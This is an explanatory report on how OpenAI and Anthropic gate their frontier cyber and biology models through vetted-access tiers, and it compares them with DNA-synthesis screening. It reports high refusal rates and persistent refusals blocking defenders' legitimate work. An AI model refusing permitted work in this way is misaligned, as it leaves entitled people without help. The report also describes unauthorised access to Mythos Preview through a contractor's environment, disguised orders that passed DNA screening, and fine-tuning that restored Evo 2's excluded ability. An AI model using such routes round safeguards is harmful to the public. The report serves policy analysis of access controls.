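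Because access is off by default, a security team's permission does not extend to the rest of the company, and an administrator can remove one employee from the approved group without affecting colleagues. Similarly, an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's program, works with Daybreak only if it belongs to an enabled project. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must by default also come from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key is of little use on a thief's own computer.

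**Resale and outside customers.** Companies may not resell Daybreak, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. They may test another organisation's systems with explicit permission, but OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes security services for outside customers from ordinary access. A separate partner programme covers these services, and its members include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners can use Blue or Red in products and services for their customers, but only the partners have direct access to the model.

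OpenAI's access tiers are weakest at proving that a user may attack a given target. OpenAI requires authorisation, but its customers are responsible for staying within it. In May the company acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users target and whether they have permission. A month later it planned to collect identifiers for the systems that enterprise customers and trusted partners operate or protect. A safeguard could then check a target's address against that list, which would be far more informative than a statement that the test is authorised.

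**Data retention.** Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. A customer has to request that separately and make sure it covers the right part of its account. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero data retention for permissive models, particularly when customers reached them through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is using the model and why. Daybreak is now available through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, but customers there still need OpenAI's approval. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most dangerous cyber model, with zero data retention generally also have to set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

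### Refusals, mistakes and missing figures

Approved users still complained about blocked work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models from OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had encountered persistent refusals with GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for vetted users. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's advanced set.

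OpenAI's main response to this complaint was GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95.0%. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said the new model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do over weeks of on-and-off attempts. He also said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped authorised researchers keep their momentum. SpecterOps was an early partner and OpenAI chose the quotation, so his account is better evidence that the model can help than of how often it does.

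Willison found OpenAI's April announcement hard to follow. He complained that it presented the self-service identity check as democratising access, while the best security tools still required an extra Google form. The later division into tiers made the rules clearer, but users must still submit a further application for the most capable models.

Red does not remove every safeguard, and a request may fail because it looks offensive or too ambiguous. Someone whose clearly defensive work is blocked can contest the block by sending support the error message, the request ID and a short description of the task, with sensitive details removed. Support can't change the result of a failed identity check, so people who fail it have no comparable way to contest the decision.

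OpenAI has mistakenly removed access at least once, when a technical fault in its verification process cut off a group of individual Blue accounts. The company apologised and said the error was its own, but the users had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI has not published how many people lost access or how many regained it.

The only enrolment figures date from April, when OpenAI was expanding access to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. It has not published the current number of Blue or Red users, approval or rejection rates, or waiting times. Its completion rates come from an internal set of requests, so they do not measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work in daily use. OpenAI has also reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June, but customers can use that tool without belonging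 to either tier.

OpenAI also hasn't published how many approved users it has caught misusing their access, how many accounts it has closed for that reason, or how many attackers have passed its checks. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate what share of malicious requests comes from verified accounts. The benefit of separate thresholds in the earlier worked example depended on that share.

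## Anthropic's move from a partner list to verified tiers

OpenAI let individuals verify their identity from the start of its cybersecurity programme. Anthropic instead began with a list of about 50 organisations, which it chose in April 2026 to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from everyone else. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Six months later it replaced the list with three access tiers that security teams can apply for.

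### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

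Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its strength in coding and reasoning. In the weeks before the launch, the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic concluded that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws.

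Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try out new ones on a less capable Opus model first. Its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model of this kind. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without any safeguards. Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair important software before then.

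On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. Many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described access to models as a new source of competitive advantage among security firms.

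A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws, so the number of flaws fixed is a better measure of Glasswing than the number found.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

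The later totals are much larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. This count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check the count, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without telling anyone.

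Open-source software leaves a better public record. Anthropic scans it with its own models, and a dashboard from Anthropic (2026) tracks what happens to the findings. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
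| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Most of the reported findings did not go through outside review. Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, and 1,862 went through the security firms. It says it has not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher count. It compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, about 0.6%. *Glasswing* (2026), by the small German outlet KIberblick, explains why Anthropic's figure is 629. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied to the report, whereas VulnCheck counts only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick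 also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement for its products.

A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched, since they can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. That share rose from about 6% in May to about 12% in November. The May figure comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which relayed a count of 1,596 reported flaws, 97 of them patched. Many of the November reports were probably recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public.

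VulnCheck has stronger evidence that repairs have stalled. On 8 September the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed. Eight weeks later it listed only 15 more, although there had been plenty of time to fix many of the older findings. During the same period, the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But one would also expect a low number if defenders learned of the flaws first, so it doesn't help much in deciding between the two explanations.

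### Why repair became the bottleneck

After a model reports a possible flaw, a person has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether somebody has already fixed it and write a report that maintainers can use. The maintainers then confirm the flaw and write and release a patch, which users have to install. Mythos Preview made the search for flaws much faster and can help write patches, but it did not add people to do the later steps. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

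They were also receiving reports from others using AI models. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that security reports had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

False alarms make the backlog worse. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix count as true positives. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Curl is heavily inspected and may not be typical, but each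 of those 19 reports still took time to assess.

The models also tend to overrate severity. Outside firms examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, and agreed with the rating for 62.4% of them. This matters to a maintainer who has time for only a few repairs and must choose which to do first.

Organisations can fix flaws more easily in their own code because they don't have to persuade a volunteer elsewhere to act. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the publicly available Opus 4.7. Giving a software company a powerful model can therefore lead fairly directly to repairs, but giving it to someone who scans other people's projects mostly creates work for those projects.

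In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic's ledger addresses part of this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash (a short code computed from the details), then releases the details when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding since publishing the hash. Until the release, however, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

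Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets open-source projects request scans. Maintainers assess the results themselves instead of waiting for Anthropic's reviewers, so the service suits projects with spare staff better than those run by one volunteer.

### The breach through a contractor's environment

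Bloomberg reported later in April that a small group of unauthorised people had used an Anthropic contractor's environment to gain access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The group reportedly kept using the model, but not for hacking.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The date, the size of the group and the claim that it used the model harmlessly come from press reports. That claim is the hardest of the three to verify, because people who enter a system without permission have a reason to describe their behaviour as innocent.

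A developer can vet every partner on a list and still overlook a contractor who handles the same model, and each partner may have contractors of its own. The risk grows with the number of organisations with access, as it did with the recipients of LLaMA. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

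Anthropic can shut an intruder out of a hosted model only after noticing the intrusion, and an intruder who asks ordinary questions from an approved environment looks much like an approved user. Checking an organisation's identity doesn't address this, so Anthropic also needs to know how the organisation protects its accounts, which computers its staff use and who can access those computers.

### Opening the programme to applicants

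Anthropic had run a separate scheme for other security professionals, the original Cyber Verification Program, since the spring. The program, described in *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, was free, and approved applicants faced fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet models. It had one level of access and didn't include Mythos.

A US government order interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June. In August, Anthropic extended some of the model's benefits to more people without giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can give a model instructions directly, and that someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to misuse it. The company therefore let Claude Security use Mythos 5 for its scans and began working with security firms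 to build the model into their products.

This works for routine defence, but a penetration tester, who looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission, needs to direct the model step by step. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026), Anthropic combined the earlier scheme with Glasswing and opened Mythos to applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
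|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
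| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the family, so an independent researcher who passes Anthropic's checks can use its most capable cyber model for defensive work. OpenAI's Blue tier, in contrast, leaves standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's safeguards still block offensive tasks outside the Defense tier, and the company warns that they may also block permitted work in any tier.

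Some activities remain forbidden even in the highest tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Approval doesn't relax the biology safeguards either.

### What Anthropic asks of applicants

Everyone has to verify their identity and describe their security work. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

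**Security controls.** For Defense Access, an organisation must currently attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant logins and stop allowing long-lived keys. Applicants for Red Team Access already have to attest to phishing-resistant logins. They must also use accounts on their organisation's own domain and devices it controls, restrict outgoing network connections and carry out background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection.

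These rules address weaknesses that an identity check misses. A key that expires within a week gives a thief less time to use it. Limits on outgoing connections make it harder to send the model's work to an unapproved computer, and background checks offer some protection against an employee who intends to misuse the model.

An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must show that its organisation runs a serious security programme, and state the team's leader and approximate size. It must also provide evidence of offensive security skill, such as professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report. Someone with authority over the system must approve each test in advance, and the applicant itself confirms that approval.

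Every administrator of an organisation in Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for API customers, counts towards the seat limit, even one who never uses the model for security. If an organisation exceeds the limit there, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The limits keep the group with access small enough that an employer should know who is in it. They could be awkward for the Glasswing members, which Anthropic is moving into Specialized Access, because 25 people is few for a company the size of Microsoft, though it can give Defense Access to the rest of its security staff.

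**Data retention.** Members normally have to let Anthropic keep records of their requests and the model's answers so that it can investigate misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models may use the programme with zero data retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic is preparing another arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, most Amazon Bedrock customers can't join through Bedrock, because it doesn't yet support the human review of automated warnings that the programme requires.

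Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants have to show that they are authorized to test the systems in question and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic's published rules for applicants don't state what the government checks, how long it may take or whether it can veto an application. This is a significant gap for foreign operators, who may have to reveal details of their country's infrastructure to the US government.

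An organisation that fails to qualify for a higher tier can keep a lower one and may reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme's rules set out no appeal. Fast removal is useful when an account may have been stolen, but making that decision final is harder to justify when a firm's business depends on the model.

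### How a small testing firm would apply

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm has eight testers and two administrators. It registered three years ago and earns most of its income by attacking clients' systems at their request.

A Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access, so the firm first opens an account in Claude Console and sets up billing. One of its administrators applies there with a company email address. She submits her ID and the firm's registration details, and attests to the security controls.

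Next comes proof that the firm really does this work. An established firm needs only one item in its own name, such as a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue, an accreditation in security testing or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams. This firm has none of these. It can use an alternative route for smaller firms, which requires all of the following:

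1. Business registration that is at least a year old.
2. Public information about its testing services.
3. At least two testers with certificates in offensive security.
4. A redacted contract document, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The alternative opens the tier to firms that can't afford an accreditation, though freelancers and recently founded companies still can't use it. Anthropic prefers links to registries and certificate issuers, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. The administrator should check everything before submitting the application, because she can't edit or cancel it afterwards.

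Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is causing delays. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets it while it waits and can use Mythos for tasks such as analysing malware.

After approval, the administrator still has to turn the access on. She creates a separate workspace, since the default one can't have the special access, and adds the eight testers. The testers and the two administrators take up ten of the 75 seats. She then opens the Programs page, turns on Red Team Access for the workspace and corrects any setting marked as unmet.

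She may be surprised that the Console requires her to turn API keys off for this tier, since the application included an attestation that the firm replaces them every seven days. Software that connects with a key needs another way to log in. Anthropic recommends that Defense customers use Workload Identity Federation, which replaces stored keys with short-lived credentials.

The testers can now use the model on the firm's own systems and for independent bug bounty research. They still can't use it for their main job, because every tier initially covers internal work only. To serve clients, the firm has to register a "managed service" and explain how it runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It must also name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may never give the model instructions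 or see its raw output.

Anthropic aims to decide on such a service in about a week, so the firm waits at least three weeks if both reviews take their full target time. If it starts client work early, it breaks the programme's terms and can lose its access. It should also tell its clients about the data rules, because Anthropic may keep details of the weaknesses the testers find.

The firm's claims do not all receive the same scrutiny:

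| Requirement | How Anthropic establishes it |
|---|---|
| Applicant's identity and the firm's legal existence | Checks an ID and business details |
| Age of the firm, public services, testers' certificates | Reviews evidence, preferably from sources it can consult itself |
| Recent client work | Reviews a redacted document or reference from the firm |
| Phishing-resistant logins, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | Asks for an attestation |
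| Number of users and ban on API keys | Enforces both in the Console |
| How the firm serves its clients | Reviews the firm's description and an officer's sign-off |

Anthropic may investigate an attestation, but its instructions to applicants require no proof of background checks or company-controlled devices. These are the controls that matter most if an employee lends out access or an outsider gets in through a poorly protected computer. An independent audit would give better assurance, but its cost could deter the small firms the alternative route is supposed to help.

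Anthropic also has limited ways to check whether the firm has permission to attack a particular system. A redacted contract shows that one client once hired the firm, but when a tester later enters a new target, Anthropic relies on the firm to have the owner's permission, much as OpenAI relies on its own customers.

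## Vetted access to biological capabilities

A security researcher who works alone can qualify for OpenAI's Blue tier or Anthropic's Defense Access, but OpenAI's biology tier admits only organisations, and the applicant must have authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. Anthropic developed its own biology programme with the US government. The DNA synthesis industry has vetted customers for much longer than either company has, and its record shows how well vetting works without enforcement.

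### Why providers vet the laboratory

Much of the vetting has already happened by the time a laboratory applies for access. An American institution that takes money from the National Institutes of Health for work with recombinant DNA needs a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two from outside the institution. Laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens must also register with the Federal Select Agent Program and appoint a "responsible official", and the FBI checks the staff who have access to the pathogens. An AI company can rely on these decisions because they were made by people who know the laboratory much better than the company does.

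A provider can also compare a request with the institution's mission. Questions about how a virus enters human cells make sense from a vaccine institute but would be odd from a marketing agency. When an individual describes a private project, the provider has little to check the description against. If something goes wrong, an institution can discipline the person responsible, hand over its records and pay damages.

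*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filtering content suits biology badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, and a novel threat may not resemble anything on a list of known threats. It proposes relying more on verifying and monitoring users, in three tiers modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. In the first tier, research institutions act as "trust anchors" and vouch for their own scientists, so the AI company doesn't have to judge thousands of biologists one by one.

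Vetting is weakest against insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. He had an employer, a mission and a legitimate reason to handle the material, and would have passed most of the checks an AI company can make. Biosafety committees don't solve this problem, because they review planned experiments and rarely see what a scientist asks an AI system. A group that only does computational work may not have a committee, and a privately funded company may not be subject to the rules that require one.

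Vouching can also shut out community laboratories, new companies and researchers in countries with little formal biosafety oversight, who may have good projects but nobody suitable to vouch for them. This exclusion is easier to justify in biology than in most of cybersecurity, because a single successful misuse could kill a great many people and no software update would undo it. In the formula given earlier for when to block a request, *H* is very large, so the provider needs strong evidence about a user before it relaxes any restrictions.

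### OpenAI's biology tier

OpenAI has described two kinds of relaxed access to its general-purpose models, and has a separate route for organisations that want its most capable biology models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers their biosafety controls, security controls and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

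The other programme, the Trusted Access tier for biology, has a public application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Through it, OpenAI offers "vetted organizations" its mainline models for legitimate work in the life sciences. Applicants don't need an existing OpenAI account number, but they must show a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose consistent with their institution's mission. OpenAI may ask for further documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

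Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models for frontier research must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. As in cybersecurity, approval for relaxed safeguards on general models doesn't include access to the specialised model. A hospital that wants help analysing patient samples can therefore apply for the biology tier without justifying access to OpenAI's strongest biology tools.

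Every applicant to the biology tier accepts an addendum to its contract with OpenAI. The addendum limits the customer to research authorised by its own institution and described in its approved application. Permitted work includes vaccine development, genomics, regulatory work, supervised teaching and the scientific assessment of companies before an investment. But if a laboratory approved for diagnostics moves into vaccine design, its permission doesn't cover the new work until it tells OpenAI.

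The customer warrants that its answers on the form are true "in all respects" and promises to report material changes. A false answer, or a failure to report in writing that an answer is out of date, counts as a material breach of the whole agreement. The employee who signs declares only that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks. An honest mistake could therefore put the institution in breach even if the employee's declaration was true. That gives a university a reason to have its research office check the form before a professor submits it.

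**Insider risk.** The customer declares that it has misconduct policies and ways to report concerns, such as anonymous reporting. It also declares "baseline" controls against insiders, such as regular access reviews, divided duties for privileged roles, and background checks "where appropriate". These measures address the Ivins problem more directly than an identity check does, but OpenAI collects the declarations through a box on the form, so they are attestations at the time of application. "Where appropriate" also leaves an institution much room to decide that it needs no background checks.

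Each institution must name a lead who is responsible for watching for insider threats and proactively overseeing use of the programme. The role resembles that of the responsible official in a laboratory registered for dangerous pathogens. It gives OpenAI someone to call and makes it less likely that each department in a large university will assume another is in charge. The lead's ability to do the job depends on what they can see. A lead who knows which staff have accounts but can't examine their requests is more likely to notice a departed employee's login than a current employee's misuse.

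The customer has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse, compromise or violation of the terms. Because suspicion is enough, a laboratory can't wait for its own inquiry to finish. Suppose a manager learns on a Friday evening that a former postdoctoral researcher's login is still active and was used that week. The manager should report it by Saturday evening, even without knowing whether the user was the researcher finishing a paper or a stranger. OpenAI can then suspend the account while the facts are still unclear.

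**Indemnity.** If anyone uses the approved login details in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities and costs, including reasonable legal fees. This applies regardless of the customer's main agreement. It also applies if a thief uses a stolen login, which gives the institution a financial reason to protect its accounts. A small biotechnology company may find it hard to insure against this risk, and fear of a large bill may tempt a company not to report an incident, although that would also breach the terms. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to indemnify it, which helps many American state universities.

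OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or impose new conditions. It can also change the terms by posting an update, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme. The addendum gives suspended customers no appeal and sets no deadline for OpenAI's decision, so a laboratory could lose access halfway through a drug project without knowing when OpenAI might restore it.

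Together, the terms move much of the daily supervision from OpenAI to the customer. This makes sense in terms of expertise, because a laboratory director can tell an unusual project from a normal one far better than an AI company can. But OpenAI then learns of many problems only if the customer notices and reports them. OpenAI has reserved the right to ask for proof, and the value of the attestations depends on how often it uses that right.

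### Anthropic's biology safeguards and verification programme

The broad biology block on Claude Fable 5 lasted until 7 August 2026. Anthropic says the block let it release the model weeks or months sooner for everybody else. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. The company's examples show why filtering biology requests is difficult. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

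When a request on Fable is blocked, the system passes it to a less capable Opus model to answer. To divert fewer requests, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It also asked internal and external experts for comments and retrained the classifier.

The new classifier diverts 85% fewer biology requests, but it still diverts professional research. If the 85% covers all biology diversions, professional research can have made up at most 15% of the original number, so most of the benefit went to patients, students and clinicians. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A vaccine researcher could see no improvement, and Anthropic would not count the researcher's diverted requests as errors, because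 the classifier is supposed to catch them.

Even established scientists can't avoid this restriction by verifying their identity through Anthropic's ordinary science schemes. On 27 August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted seats for a year to laboratories whose leader it could verify as a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists and chemists who qualified were still limited to Opus models, and needed another programme to use the stronger model in their own field.

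Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology-related work, but keeps the safeguards in other fields. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on giving access to more organisations, including some abroad.

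According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest model is now available to "vetted organizations" through the verification programmes, and life scientists apply through the one for their field. Anthropic's announcements don't give the number of participants or the approval rate, and they leave the government's role as vague as it is in Specialized Access for security work. A researcher without an institution can't tell from the announcements whether applying is worthwhile.

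By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic makes an exception for some security customers but mentions none for life scientists. This may be a serious obstacle for a drug company, since its requests could contain the structure of a compound it hasn't yet patented.

Excluded researchers miss out on help with tasks such as protein design. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 biological targets, a common early step in making a drug, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. On a 24-hour protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. On this task at least, relaxed safeguards may matter more to a scientist than a stronger model. The similar scores also suggest that Anthropic has to guard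 its Opus models nearly as carefully as Mythos.

### The older regime for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have faced the same problem since the 2000s. A customer submits a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. In 2009 several large firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen both the customer and the sequence. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

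A careful provider handles an order roughly as follows:

1. It establishes who the customer is, checks the name against sanctions lists, and looks for a real institution and a plausible reason to buy synthetic DNA.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a worrying match, a trained person examines it, since many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones.
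4. For a sequence that is in fact of concern, the provider asks about the project and for evidence such as a biosafety approval.
5. It then fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record, and may report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

The two checks support each other. An order for a gene from a dangerous virus may be legitimate if it comes from a registered vaccine laboratory, but the same order from a new company with a residential address warrants a phone call. Most orders match nothing of concern, so providers can reserve time-consuming questions for a few customers. An AI company has a harder job because it has no finite list of dangerous sentences to compare a request with. It also has less time to check, since a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds, while a DNA company can investigate before it ships an order.

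The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. The standard covers the production and quality control of synthetic gene fragments, genes and genomes, and includes requirements for biosecurity screening. Buyers and governments can cite it in a contract or rule instead of inventing their own procedure. A certificate is evidence that a provider follows the procedure, but it doesn't show how many disguised orders the provider would catch.

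#### What tests of the providers found

In an FBI-approved test of the procedure, published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, using simple methods to disguise the orders. Thirty-six shipped them. Some of these belonged to the consortium, so membership in a voluntary scheme did not guarantee effective screening.

This result is very bad for the sequence check and almost as bad for the customer check, which should have prompted more questions. In the providers' defence, US law controlled the complete virus but didn't forbid selling such fragments. A provider that investigated every doubtful order would also have spent time doing so and lost customers to competitors that didn't.

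AI design tools create a further difficulty because they can produce proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in a *Science* paper led by Microsoft, generated tens of thousands of such variants on a computer and ran them through four screening tools, which missed many. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the variants predicted most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins to test that prediction. The episode supports part of Feldman and colleagues' complaint about content filters, but also shows that developers can fix a filter quickly once someone privately reports a weakness.

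#### The legal position

When senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in early 2026, no federal law required every American provider to screen its orders. Their bill would have the Commerce Department write such a requirement. Until then the federal government had relied on guidance and on conditions attached to research funding. A framework that the White House science office issued in 2024 told researchers with federal money to buy only from providers that attested to screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to add means of enforcement. The administration's AI Action Plan again called for enforcement that July, in place of voluntary attestation. The office missed its deadline, which left laboratories and providers unsure which rules to prepare for.

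A condition on federal funding applies to a university that wants a grant but not to a privately funded buyer, who may be the one to worry about.

The UK's October 2024 screening guidance for providers and users recommends checks on both customers and sequences, but it is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty for companies selling synthetic DNA of concern in the EU. The proposal would also cover makers of benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories print their own DNA. It will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states have adopted it and its obligations have taken effect.

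Benchtop DNA synthesis machines raise the same problem as downloadable AI weights. Once a customer owns the machine, the manufacturer can see what the customer prints only if the machine has to check in before each job. When DNA is ordered by mail, a customer refused by one provider can try another that may not know about the refusal. AI access has the same weakness, and better software won't fix it. The AI Action Plan proposed a way for DNA providers to share information about potentially malicious customers. AI companies that vet biologists separately also need to share such information, and they face the same difficulty in sharing suspicions about people who may be innocent.

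### Specialised models and the data behind them

Besides general-purpose chatbots, scientists use specialised biological models that learn from protein structures or genomes and produce new designs. University groups build many of these models and usually publish the code and weights so that others can check and extend the work. Under managed access, researchers would apply to use the riskier models, much as they already apply to a committee for people's genetic data, which is restricted to protect privacy.

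AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting how biological molecules fit together, shows that developers can restrict access to a biological model and that scientists dislike it when they do. DeepMind described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 but at first let outsiders use it only through a website with daily limits. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs had a commercial interest in the model, so safety was hardly the only motive. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that they couldn't verify a published result without the code. In November DeepMind released the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied. By then other groups had started to publish similarly designed models, including one from MIT that allowed commercial use.

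Developers can also leave dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for its open genome model Evo 2, so the model performed poorly on them. But Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on public virus sequences. Excluding data has a lasting effect only if the data are hard to get elsewhere.

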